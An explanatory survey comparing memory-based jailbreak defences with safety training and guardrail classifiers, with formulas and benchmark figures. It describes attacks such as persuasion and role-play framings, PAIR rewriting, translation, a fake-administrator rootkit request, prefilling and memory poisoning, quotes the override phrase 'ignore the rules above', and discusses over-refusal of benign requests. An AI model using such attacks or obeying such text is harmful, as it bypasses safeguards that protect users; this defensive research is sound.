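# Memory-based defences for language models compared with safety training and guardrail classifiers

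## Three places where a defence can keep its safety knowledge

A large language model generates text by running a prompt through billions of numbers, called weights, which its developers set during training. Developers also train most chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) defines a jailbreak attack as a transformation of an unsafe request x into a new prompt x′ that keeps the harmful intent and gets past the model's safety behaviour. The new prompt may be a persuasive cover story, a coding exercise that hides the request, or the original request with its letters reversed.

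Defences against jailbreaks can work in three ways. Safety training changes the weights of the protected model, the model whose answers the defence has to keep safe. A guardrail classifier is a separate trained filter that checks the protected model's inputs or outputs. A memory-based defence stores rules or past attacks outside any model's weights and consults them at each request.

*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a memory-based defence of the same name, traces a prompt that uses a persuasive framing to ask for ivory-trafficking locations. If safety training is the only defence, the prompt goes straight to the model, and any refusal has to come from the model's weights. If the model doesn't refuse, the developer collects similar prompts, pairs them with refusals and trains the model again.

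A guardrail classifier reads the prompt first and labels it safe or unsafe. If the label is unsafe, the user receives a refusal and the protected model never runs. If the classifier mislabels the ivory prompt, the developer can retrain the classifier on it without changing the protected model.

MEMBRANE also puts a guard in front of the protected model, but this guard first searches a store for entries that resemble the prompt and uses them in its decision. In the trace, the guard let the ivory prompt through. The system then wrote a new entry and filed it under persuasion rather than wildlife crime. The entry describes what to block and a neighbouring request to allow, which here is observing wildlife legally. No weights changed, and the guard can retrieve the entry when a later prompt uses the same kind of persuasion on another topic.

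Two questions therefore define the families: where does the safety knowledge sit, and what changes when a new attack appears?

| Family | Where the safety knowledge sits | What changes after a new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Weights of the protected model | Those weights |
| Guardrail classifier | Weights of a separate guard | The guard's weights |
| Memory-based defence | Entries in an external store | One or more entries |

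Researchers often sort defences by where they act rather than where they keep their safety knowledge. *JPU* (2026), a paper that links jailbreak defence to machine unlearning, separates filters on inputs and outputs from internal methods that adjust a model's parameters or its decoding. This groups MEMBRANE with ordinary guardrail classifiers because both are filters, even though they learn differently.

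The table covers the knowledge that a defence adds. A memory-based defence still needs a model to read the entries, and that model's weights already contain some knowledge of what is harmful. MEMBRANE's guard is Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Choi and colleagues found that, on average across seven test conditions, this guard let through 52.8% of harmful prompts with no memory and 11.2% with the complete memory system. The store accounts for most of the improvement, but the guard caught nearly half the harmful prompts without it.

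A defence can also give its stored rules directly to the protected model instead of to a guard, as in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*. At step t, the model's answer to input x is f(x; R). The weights of f stay fixed, while the rule store R starts empty and grows as attacks arrive.

Training the guard and training the protected model are different interventions, but papers do not always distinguish them. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier method, Rapid Response, as fine-tuning "LLMs" on a few samples of a new attack. They object that frequent fine-tuning is expensive and can make a model forget other things it has learned. Forgetting matters most if the fine-tuned model is the one that answers users. Retraining a separate guard does not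 change the protected model's answers, so any damage is limited to the guard wrongly blocking or allowing requests.

The experiments of Choi and colleagues can cause the same confusion. To compare a memory with further training, they fine-tuned two guards, one based on Qwen3-8B and one on Llama Guard 3, a guardrail classifier from Meta. The protected model in their main tests was also a Qwen3-8B, but they did not retrain it. Their comparison is therefore direct evidence about guard fine-tuning but not about safety training.

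### Borderline cases

Some defences keep safety knowledge outside the weights but do not count as memory-based. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) introduced In-Context Defense, which places a fixed set of harmful requests and model refusals before every user query. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tests sets of three example refusals, and *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) uses just one. Anyone can read the examples, but the defence does not look anything up, since every query gets the same ones, and the set does not grow after a new attack.

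Chen, Wei and colleagues tested In-Context Defense on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters against Skeleton Key, an attack that its fixed examples did not cover. The average share of successful attacks fell only from 53.4% to 40.6%, and on the Qwen model it rose from 42.9% to 48.0%. With examples of a different jailbreak, the average was 42.5%. With four examples that matched the attack, it fell below 10%. The researchers' own system, Safety Context Retrieval, is a memory-based defence that searches a growing pool for examples similar to each query. Neither method changes the protected model's weights, so the gain came from the matching examples in the prompt.

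A written policy that never changes falls outside the definition for a similar reason. Choi and colleagues describe two such systems for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. TrustAgent inserts a written safety constitution into the agent's planning, and ShieldAgent compiles written policies into rules that a program can check. In both, people fix the safety knowledge before deployment and have to re-engineer the system to cover a new threat. Researchers sometimes freeze a memory too. Choi and colleagues did so for their main results, so that every guard used a fixed decision rule during the test. A frozen memory still counts as memory-based, because the system built it from past interactions, searches it at each request and can start editing it again.

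Entries can also be activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it reads a prompt. *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes MAAG, a system that keeps one bank of activations from known attacks and another from benign prompts. It uses the model layer at which the two kinds differ most. For a new prompt, MAAG retrieves the most similar vectors from each bank and averages them into one attack vector and one benign vector. If the prompt's activations have a higher cosine similarity to the attack vector, the preliminary label is "jailbreak". Two further model-based agents then simulate and check a response, and the system adds the outcome to the banks.

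The lookup in MAAG could reasonably be called a classifier because it does the same job. But it belongs with the memory-based defences because its knowledge of attacks consists of stored vectors, and adding or removing vectors can change its decisions without retraining. The vectors depend on the model that produced them, so a bank built from one model would not simply work with another.

A trained guard that also retrieves examples is the hardest case to place, because its safety knowledge sits in both its weights and its library. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a moderation system from Meta, uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fine-tuned to judge a prompt alongside the two nearest safe and two nearest unsafe examples from a library. It starts with the trained knowledge of a guardrail classifier but adapts like a memory-based defence, through changes to its library.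 The team tested the library's contribution on an outside dataset, I2P++, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which has a maximum of 1 and is higher when a classifier ranks unsafe prompts above safe ones. With the guard's weights unchanged, the score was 0.229 using a library drawn from the original training data and 0.791 using examples from outside data. The new examples came from the validation portions of I2P++ and one other dataset, so the library held examples closely related to the test prompts.

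Memory-based defences, which use a store to recognise harmful requests, can also be confused with defences that protect an agent's ordinary memory. Many agents keep a memory of users, earlier conversations and completed tasks, and attackers can plant instructions there for the agent to act on weeks later. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against this called A-MemGuard, which retrieves related memories, compares the reasoning that each one leads to, and treats disagreement as a sign of tampering. The two kinds of defence can overlap, since A-MemGuard also distils the attacks it detects into "lesson memories" for later use, and that component on its own would count as a memory-based defence.

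### Attack success, false refusals and F1

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that get through a defence. The false refusal rate (FRR) is the share of benign requests that the defence refuses. Neither rate means much alone, because a defence can get an ASR of zero by refusing every request or an FRR of zero by admitting every request.

Choi and colleagues combine the two in a score they call F1, the harmonic mean of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of benign requests admitted:

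F1 = 2(1 − ASR)(1 − FRR) / [(1 − ASR) + (1 − FRR)]

The harmonic mean is low if either share is low. A defence that refuses everything scores 0, whereas a plain average would give it 50%. Other studies use F1 in its usual machine-learning sense, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so F1 values from different papers may not be comparable.

For a worked example, take Llama Guard 3 under PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful prompt in light of the target's replies. Choi and colleagues ran it on 320 harmful prompts derived from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and on 320 benign counterparts. Llama Guard 3 had an ASR of 41.6% and an FRR of 3.4%, which corresponds to 133 harmful prompts admitted and 11 benign prompts refused. It therefore refused 58.4% of the harmful prompts and admitted 96.6% of the benign ones:

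F1 = 2(0.584)(0.966) / (0.584 + 0.966) = 0.728, or 72.8%

The next table shows how misleading ASR can be on its own. It gives results under the PAIR attack on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, and includes a hypothetical guard for reference.

| Guard | ASR | FRR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Refuses everything (hypothetical) | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| TrustAgent | 4.0% | 85.2% | 25.6% |
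| MEMBRANE | 44.3% | 7.4% | 69.5% |

TrustAgent's ASR is about eleven times lower than MEMBRANE's, but it achieves this by refusing 85% of legitimate tasks, which few operators would accept. MEMBRANE has by far the best F1 score of the four, yet it still admits 44% of the harmful tasks. F1 weighs the two kinds of error equally, so an operator who fears one much more than the other should look at both rates.

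All three numbers depend on how the experimenters count. On HarmBench, Choi and colleagues score the guard's decision, so a harmful prompt that the guard lets through counts as a successful attack even if the protected model would have refused it. Chen, Wei and colleagues use a judge model to read the protected model's response, and count an attack as successful only if that response is harmful. ASRs measured under the two rules are therefore not directly comparable.

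The choice of benign prompts matters as much. Choi and colleagues used a language model to generate benign counterparts to the HarmBench prompts. Human raters scored how harmful these looked at an average of 1.23 out of 5, so they resemble everyday traffic. Llama Guard 3 had an FRR of 3.4% on them, compared with 18.7% on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of benign prompts chosen to look dangerous.

A defence's results also depend on the model it protects. In *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a defence should be judged by its gain over the model's native alignment, meaning the refusals the model produces with no added defence. The HarmBench results support this. Under PAIR, Qwen3-8B had an ASR of 91.9% without a guard and 16.0% behind MEMBRANE, while GPT-5-Mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, had an ASR of 11.2% with no added guard.

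### Four grounds of comparison

Robustness is the ability to stop attacks without refusing ordinary users. Evidence for it starts with ASR and FRR, measured on the same prompts for every defence. Results against published attacks don't show that a defence can withstand a determined opponent, because an adaptive attack, one optimised against that particular defence, can produce very different results. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Llama Guard 3 on harmful prompts fell from 100% under a standard attack to 2% under an adaptive one, while that of the paper's own detector, LADE, fell from 100% to 48%.

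Adaptability concerns how a defence changes after a new attack appears. All three families can adapt in principle; *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that developers can retrain or fine-tune a classifier against evolving threats. Comparing them requires knowing how many examples an update needs, how long it takes, how far ASR falls on a previously unseen attack, and whether FRR rises as a result. In their live-stream experiments, Choi and colleagues made the guard judge each prompt before the system could learn from it, so that the memory could not score well on prompts it had already stored. The Class-RAG team's claim that library edits take effect in minutes to hours, compared with days to weeks for retraining, is an engineering estimate rather than a timed result.

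Defences can be compared by the overhead they add to each request and the work each update takes. The overhead includes delay, model calls, tokens and GPU memory, ideally measured on the same hardware for all the defences. The work of updating is easier to misjudge. Training the Class-RAG classifier took less than 3.5 GPU hours, so if a retraining cycle lasts days or weeks, most of that time goes on collecting data, labelling it and testing the result.

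Readable entries are a first step towards interpretability. Stronger evidence would be that an operator can trace a refusal to a particular entry, delete that entry, and see the decision change. MEMBRANE's text entries make this check possible, while MAAG's vectors can be traced and deleted but not read. It also matters whether the defence produces an explanation in actual use. Class-RAG's training examples cite the reference examples and include a passage of reasoning, but in operation the classifier stops after a single token, before producing either.

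## How memory-based defences store and reuse past attacks

After an attack, a memory-based defence stores an entry about it. When a later request arrives, the system retrieves the entries that most resemble it, and a model or a numerical rule uses these entries to make a decision. Choi and colleagues write this decision as G(x | M), where G is the guard, x is the request and M is the store of entries. The systems in this section learn only by changing M, without training the protected model or the guard.

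A memory-based defence must know that an attack took place before it can store it. A guard that misses a jailbreak does not flag its own mistake, so the system needs another way to identify the attack. Safety Context Retrieval adds examples after someone identifies a new attack. SafetyMem (2026) learns from prompts that are already correctly labelled, and MEMBRANE used benchmark labels to build the store for its main tests. MAAG instead uses two more models to check its first guess.

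Retrieval usually relies on cosine similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The system then compares the request's vector u with each stored vector v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The bottom divides out their lengths, so only direction counts. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and perpendicular ones score 0. MEMBRANE rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1 using s = 1 − D/2, where D = 1 − cos(u, v). This turns 0.96 into 0.98 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

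Each system also needs a rule for how many entries to retrieve. Safety Context Retrieval takes the four entries closest to the request, however dissimilar they are, so even a request for a cake recipe retrieves four attacks. SafetyMem retrieves only entries above a similarity threshold, so it may retrieve none.

A request that is highly similar to a stored entry shares its subject or phrasing but may still be harmless. For example, a customs officer's question about ivory smuggling could be very similar to a smuggler's. The content of the entry therefore matters as much as the search that finds it.

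### Raw examples placed in the prompt

The simplest memory entry pairs a past attack with the answer the model should have given. Chen and colleagues started the store for Safety Context Retrieval with 50,000 plainly worded harmful requests and their refusals from the public dataset WildJailbreak.

When someone identifies a new attack, the system applies it to a batch of harmful requests. Each new entry is a pair [a(p), F(p)], where p is a plain request, a(p) is the same request disguised by the attack, and F(p) is the response to the plain request from F, a model that reliably gives safe responses. If the attack translates requests into Marathi, for example, the system stores the Marathi prompt with a refusal of the original request. Most chat models already refuse plain harmful requests, so developers can write entries against an attack before they have any model that resists it. Chen and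 colleagues expect people to check the safe responses lightly. In their tests, they added 100 examples of each new attack.

For each request, an embedding model compares the user's prompt with every stored harmful prompt. The system copies the four closest, with their safe responses, into the protected model's prompt, under an instruction that presents them as examples of what not to do. The user's request comes last. The protected model then answers the request itself, with no separate guard and nothing forcing it to refuse.

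Chen and colleagues tested three models against two attacks and found that two retrieved examples reduced attack success almost as much as four. The average attack success rate, judged on the models' responses, was 55.9% with no defence, 18.5% with two examples and 16.2% with four.

All this depends on the search returning the right kind of attack. The researchers measured how often it did so in stores of 500 to 50,000 entries. For Skeleton Key and ReNeLLM, which hides a request inside a task such as completing code, retrieval accuracy approached 100% once the store held 8 to 16 examples of the attack. Accuracy was lower for translation, which the researchers attributed to multilingual prompts already in the store. These attacks give every request a similar wrapper, which probably makes them easy to find. An attack like PAIR, which rewrites each prompt separately, gives the search less shared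 wording to match.

Since the store contains only attacks, the model receives four harmful examples and a warning even when a request is innocent. Chen and colleagues tested whether this damaged ordinary performance. The average score stayed at 63.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and fell from 70.3% to 69.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But mathematics problems don't look dangerous, and these tests cannot show whether the examples make a model refuse harmless questions that do, such as one about poisonous plants.

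### Attack patterns and procedural rules

*SafetyMem* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) stores an account of how each attack works as well as examples of it. Its "semantic" memory holds attack patterns, and its "episodic" memory holds rules for analysing a request. The names are a little confusing because the patterns are the entries that contain past episodes.

Each pattern has a type (such as role-play), an explanation of the trick, and a list of prompts that used it. The system compares a new jailbreak with every prompt on every list. If the best match is above a threshold, a language model reads the matching pattern and decides whether the new prompt uses the same trick. If it does, the system adds the prompt to that pattern's list. Otherwise the model writes a new pattern. Wang and colleagues built their store from the 858 jailbreaks left after they removed duplicates from a much larger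 collection and filtered it.

The system retrieves patterns in nearly the same way when it is in use. It scores stored prompts by vector similarity (70% of the weight) and matching keywords (30%), with a threshold of 0.5. It takes up to five candidates and passes on the pattern linked to the best one. Because it searches the stored prompts, not the explanations, it can retrieve a pattern only if the new request resembles one of that pattern's past cases. The search could therefore miss a known trick in a very unfamiliar form, even if the written explanation describes it accurately.

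Each rule has a name, a rationale, a set of objectives and a list of actions. The system includes the whole rule set in every analysis, so rules need no retrieval. A changed rule can affect any later request, while a changed pattern affects only the requests for which the system retrieves it.

When the system mislabels a prompt, it makes a second call to a language model, the "reflector", which receives the prompt, the correct label, the current rules and any matching pattern. The reflector can modify a rule, add one or leave the rules alone. It is instructed to prefer modifying rules to adding them, to add or change at most two steps at a time, and to make general improvements rather than patches for a single case. The system then tests the revised rules on the failed prompt and on related test cases. If the label is still wrong, it repeats the process up to three times.

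The reflector's instructions contain a worked example in which the original rule has one action, inferring the user's core intent. The request that gets past this rule comes from a user who claims to be the system administrator, authorises the model to switch off its security audits, and asks for a rootkit, a tool that hides an intruder's presence on a computer. The revised rule keeps the original action and adds two checks, one for permissions the user has invented and one for conversations that move step by step towards illegal output. The revision targets false authority in general, so it would also apply to someone posing as a police officer.

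SafetyMem also learns from attacks that it blocks. A language model receives the blocked prompt with the current rules and patterns, and writes three variants intended to get past them, each with an explanation of why it should work. The system checks that a variant keeps the original harmful aim and then runs the defence on it. If the variant gets through, it goes back into the queue as a new failure, which can lead to another rule change. The defence can therefore find some of its weak points before an attacker does, but only those that the model can generate variants to exploit.

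When a real request arrives, an auditing model infers what the user wants, checks that aim against the rules, and assesses what would happen if the protected model complied. It returns a yes or no with written reasons. All the memory entries are text, so one model can read entries written by another. Wang and colleagues report that memories built with GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, two much larger models, also made LLaMA3-8B more robust.

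The researchers removed one part at a time to see what each contributes, and tested the system on 483 disguised harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. Llama Guard 3 judged which responses were harmful, and keyword matching identified refusals. With LLaMA3-8B, the complete system had an ASR of 15.8% and an FRR of 12.6%. Removing the rules raised ASR the most, to 28.5%. Removing the patterns raised ASR to 21.9% and more than doubled FRR, to 29.3%, so the patterns seem to help the auditor clear innocent requests as well as catch harmful ones. Without the harder variants, ASR was 18.3% and FRR was 17.6%.

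As the number of jailbreaks in the learning set grew to 100, GPT-3.5-turbo's ASR fell from 58.9% to 26.7%, but its FRR rose from 20.5% to 30.5%. Wang and colleagues suspected overfitting and added benign prompts to the learning data.

One of the paper's case studies looks a lot like a false refusal, although the paper presents it as a successful detection. The prompt asks for a story in which a vet ends a dog's pregnancy because it threatens the dog's life. The auditor found no risk without a retrieved pattern, but with one it flagged the request as a possible account of an illegal or ethically sensitive procedure. The pattern gave the auditor a reason for suspicion but no information about when a similar story would be fine.

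### Paired entries

MEMBRANE stores that missing information in the entry, beside the conditions for blocking. The entry also records the attack strategy, the action the attacker wants and the intended harm. The strategy comes from a fixed list of eight, including persuasion, role-play and encoding the request, with an "other" option for anything that does not fit.

In one example from Choi and colleagues, the underlying request is for a long passage from the copyrighted novel *A Game of Thrones*. The PAIR attack rewrites this as an order to an ancient scribe to reconstruct a lost chapter in the author's voice or face deactivation. The benign counterpart is a request for an analysis of the political intrigue in a key scene. The resulting entry, titled "Role Injection: S8 Intellectual Property", is an instruction to block an assumed persona combined with a request that depends on close knowledge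 of a protected work, and to allow analysis or criticism that does not reproduce the text.

The system learns from such pairs, a harmful prompt and a benign counterpart. After the guard has judged both, the verdict is "jailbroken" if it admitted the harmful one, "over-refusal" if it blocked the benign one, and "correct" otherwise. A language model called the planner then looks at the verdict and at the entries that the search retrieved, and chooses one of four actions:

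- Create a new entry if no retrieved entry covers the pattern.
- Update an entry that covers the pattern but needs sharper conditions.
- Delete an entry that misled the guard.
- Skip the interaction if an existing entry already deals with it.

Whether the planner creates a new entry or updates an existing one depends mainly on whether the store already covers the attack, so the verdict alone does not settle it. A successful jailbreak may need only an update if the store already describes its strategy. In the *Game of Thrones* case, the guard correctly blocked the attack, but the planner still created an entry because nothing in the store covered it.

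A second language model, the writer, fills in the fields of each new or updated entry. It is instructed to classify the attack by intent and to name the entry after the strategy, not the topic. It bases the blocking conditions on the harmful prompt and the exceptions on the benign counterpart.

A validator, which is ordinary code with no language model in it, then accepts or rejects the result. It rejects an entry with missing or malformed fields, an entry whose cosine similarity to an existing one is above 0.85, and any addition that would take the store past 200 entries. The writer has no control over an entry's authority weight, a number that multiplies its similarity score during retrieval. This restriction matters when an attacker tries to poison the store.

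Retrieval has two stages. First, an embedding model converts each complete entry, including its strategy, conditions and exceptions, into a vector, and the search collects the 15 entries closest to the request. A language model then labels each candidate "applies", "maybe" or "does not apply". It is instructed to look for the same attack mechanism and ignore shared names, dates or addresses. The system drops the entries that do not apply and passes up to five of the rest to the guard. If no entry is labelled "applies", the guard receives the original top five with their labels, and if the check would leave no entries, it receives the top two. The guard can therefore receive attack entries alongside an innocent request, and must then rely on the exceptions in those entries to avoid refusing it.

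The guard receives the request, a list of forbidden categories and the stored entries that passed the relevance check. It returns a decision, a short reason and, if it blocks the request, a refusal for the user. Both the relevance check and the guard receive the request between markers, with an instruction to treat it as text to classify. This should keep them from obeying text in the request such as "ignore the rules above".

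For agents, entries also describe the action the agent would take and a condition under which that action is safe. In one harmful task, an agent has to find doctoral students' websites and email the students that their work is worthless. The benign counterpart uses the same search and email tools to send compliments. Because the guard cannot distinguish the two tasks by their tools, the safe condition in the entry is that the request's stated purpose is to encourage the recipient.

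The published examples also show where the scheme is weaker than its description. The planner created the ivory-trafficking entry because the existing entries, which already covered persuasion and non-violent crime, did not mention wildlife. The system should ignore such differences in topic. The labels for the eight strategies are not entirely consistent either. Two prompts each asked the model to act as a simulated AI agent for research, but one was labelled persuasion and the other role-play. The search uses the text of the whole entry, so it can still find an entry with a doubtful label.

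A pair is also less useful when its benign request is easy to tell apart from the attack. The exception in the ivory entry is almost a copy of the benign counterpart, a request for places to photograph elephants legally, which few guards would confuse with trafficking. A real researcher who asks how ivory markets work is a harder case, and the entry does not cover it. In a live system, attacks would also arrive without benign counterparts. AgentHarm supplies them, and a language model wrote them in advance for HarmBench. Choi and colleagues leave generating them during service to future work.

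### What the form of an entry contributes

Choi and colleagues measured the value of each part of MEMBRANE by starting with a bare guard and adding one component at a time. The table shows the results on HarmBench, averaged over five runs and seven test conditions (the six attacks and the unmodified prompts). The guard and its weights were the same in every row.

| Configuration | ASR | FRR | F1 |
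|---|---|---|---|
| Guard with no memory | 52.8% | 4.3% | 60.5% |
| Raw examples | 42.4% | 1.9% | 71.5% |
| One-sided typed entries | 15.5% | 13.7% | 85.0% |
| Entries with fields for exceptions | 13.7% | 12.2% | 86.6% |
| Paired learning | 13.2% | 3.7% | 91.0% |
| Relevance check | 11.2% | 3.9% | 92.0% |

The raw examples were past requests stored with the guard's verdicts. They helped, but the guard still admitted 42% of harmful prompts. Switching to typed entries, which describe the attack in separate fields such as strategy and intended harm, cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 15.5%, the largest improvement in the table. A stored prompt about ivory helps mainly against similar prompts, while an entry describing a research pretext for obtaining operational details can also help against a prompt about weapons.

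The same generality explains the rise in false refusals. A broad description of an attack fits many innocent requests too, since students and journalists also say they are doing research. One-sided entries gave the guard only reasons to block such requests. The false refusal rate rose from 1.9% with raw examples to 13.7%, or from about 6 to about 44 of the 320 benign prompts.

Adding fields for exceptions left FRR at 12.2%, because the system was not yet learning from benign counterparts and the writer had little to put in those fields. Paired learning supplied the content, and FRR fell to 3.7%, or about 12 prompts in 320. ASR barely moved, from 13.7% to 13.2%, so the guard refused fewer innocent requests without admitting more attacks. In a separate test, removing paired learning from the complete system raised FRR from 3.5% to 15.3%.

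Results on AgentHarm were similar but weaker for typed entries. One-sided entries reduced ASR from 30.3% to 18.7%, but FRR rose from 12.7% to 27.3%, and F1 gained only 0.2 points over raw examples. Pairing then lowered FRR to 13.2% and raised F1 to 81.2%. The relevance check added only 0.1 points, compared with 1.0 on HarmBench. The evidence therefore supports pairing more strongly than typed entries alone.

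There are two reasons for caution about the exact figures. The researchers ran this experiment on a later build of the system and advise readers to look only at the differences between rows. The bigger concern is that the same model wrote the HarmBench counterparts used for learning and testing, so the memory may have learned the style of the test prompts. A check with outside prompts is somewhat reassuring, as adding the complete memory reduced the same guard's FRR on the dangerous-looking prompts of OR-Bench-Hard from 56.9% to 33.5%. This is a real improvement, but the guard still refuses far too many harmless requests.

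### Banks of activations

MAAG also has a benign bank, but it is separate from the attack bank, and no particular attack is linked to a particular exception. MAAG doesn't need an embedding model because it takes its vectors directly from the language model as the model processes the prompt.

The system uses the activations at the prompt's last token, the final word or piece of a word. In most language models this is the only position whose activations can reflect the entire prompt. A model has many layers, each with its own activations, and Leng and colleagues choose the layer l that gives the lowest value of

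(1/n) Σ cos(h_l(aᵢ), h_l(bᵢ))

Here aᵢ is a stored attack, bᵢ is a stored benign prompt, and h_l gives a prompt's activations at layer l. A low average means the activations of attacks and benign prompts point in different directions at that layer, which makes the two easier to tell apart.

The decision is a variant of the nearest-neighbour rule. In its standard form, this rule finds the k stored items closest to a new one and adopts the label that most of them carry. MAAG instead compares the prompt x with the averages of its closest attack vectors, hᵃ, and benign vectors, hᵇ, and labels it a jailbreak if

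cos(hᵃ, h(x)) > cos(hᵇ, h(x))

and benign if the inequality runs the other way.

Because MAAG averages the retrieved vectors, it can label a prompt benign even when the prompt's nearest neighbour is an attack. For example, if the vectors were arrows on a sheet of paper, the three retrieved attacks might lie at 5, 60 and 60 degrees from the new prompt, and the three benign vectors all at 30 degrees. The nearest neighbour is an attack, but the average of the attack vectors lies at about 42 degrees, further away than the benign average, so MAAG labels the prompt benign. Averaging protects the system against one odd entry in the bank. It also means that a close match with one known attack may not be enough to flag a prompt, which is a drawback when a new attack has only one or two entries.

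The rule has no "neither" option, so a prompt unlike anything in the banks still receives the label of the nearer average, even if both averages are far away and almost equally distant. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that the activations of new attacks can closely resemble those of benign prompts, which is why the system has a second stage. One agent drafts a response to the request. Another checks whether the draft gives harmful help or refuses something innocent, and whether the preliminary label was right. If the draft fails, the checking agent sends corrections and the first agent revises the response until it passes.

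Storing activations avoids keeping and processing long texts as the bank grows, but it requires access to the protected model's activations, so it cannot protect a commercial model that returns only text. The bank also depends on the two agents' judgement. If they wrongly approve a jailbreak, its activations enter the benign bank and shift the benign average towards similar attacks.

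## How safety training and guardrail classifiers work

Safety training and guardrail classifiers both keep what they learn about harm in trained weights, so neither looks anything up when a request arrives.

### Teaching a model to refuse

The simplest form of safety training is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect harmful requests, write a refusal for each, and adjust the model's weights to make those refusals more probable. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each position it gives every possible next token a probability. Training minimises the loss

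L(θ) = −E[ Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y_<t) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a request, y is the refusal the developers want, yₜ is its t-th token, and y_<t is everything before that token. π_θ is the probability the model gives to the token, and E is the average over the training examples. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. The formula is not specific to safety, and with different examples the same loss trains a model to write database queries or to comply with harmful requests.

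Supervised fine-tuning only shows the model what to write. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also shows it what to avoid, by pairing a preferred response y⁺ with a rejected one y⁻. For a harmful request, the preferred response is a refusal and the rejected one is a harmful answer. The loss is

L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log [π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] ) ]

π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, so each fraction measures how much more or less likely a response has become. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely training holds the model to the frozen copy. At the start both fractions equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the refusal becomes twice as likely and the harmful answer half as likely, then with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.22. Developers can also include benign requests,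 with a helpful answer as the preferred response and a needless refusal as the rejected one.

A model trained on plainly worded requests may still answer disguised ones. Adversarial training therefore adds the disguises. In its ideal form, it minimises the loss under the worst attack a in some set A:

min over θ of E[ max over a in A of L(θ; a(x), r) ]

where a(x) is the disguised request and r is the refusal. Nobody can search every possible attack, so in practice developers train on a large sample of them. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, compared Tulu-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with a version that had received safety training on the WildJailbreak dataset. On 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts, training cut ASR from 79.8% to 2.3%. FRR on 250 benign prompts written in a similar style rose from zero to 1.2%, or three prompts. The test prompts came from the same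 dataset as the training prompts, however, so the result shows how well the model learned familiar kinds of disguise and not how it would handle a new one.

These methods teach a model which response to give but not how to work out whether a request breaks a rule. In 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. A model receives a request along with the relevant policy and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A second model with access to the policy scores the results, and the developers keep the high-scoring ones. They then remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy without seeing it. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning, using the second model's scores as the reward.

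The policy is readable text, but the trained model works from its weights, so developers have to train it again if they change a rule. An operator of SafetyMem can edit the rule itself. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists later methods that also train models to reason about safety, including Reasoning-to-Defend, SaRO and ERPO, which adds preference optimisation.

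### Why trained refusals can be shallow

Most refusals begin in one of a few ways. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which had received no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers forced every answer to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%.

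Safety training can make a model appear safe by changing little more than the first few tokens of its answers, because the base model has presumably learned from ordinary writing that people who open with an apology don't go on to give instructions. To test this, Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained and base models at each token of a set of harmful answers. They used the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities for the next token and grows as the probabilities differ. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer is under way, a safety-trained model continues it in much the same way as the base model.

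The training process helps explain this. People write example refusals that refuse from the start, rather than ones that begin a harmful answer and then stop. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise.

Attackers can exploit the gap with a prefilling attack, in which they write the start of the model's answer and let it continue. This is easy with an open model, and some commercial interfaces have also allowed it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that newer models still had the weakness. When the researchers supplied the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer, refusal rates fell from about 100% to below 10% on several models, including OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but refused less than 25% of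 the time after 100 tokens. The researchers looked for refusal phrases only in the next 50 tokens, so they would have missed later refusals.

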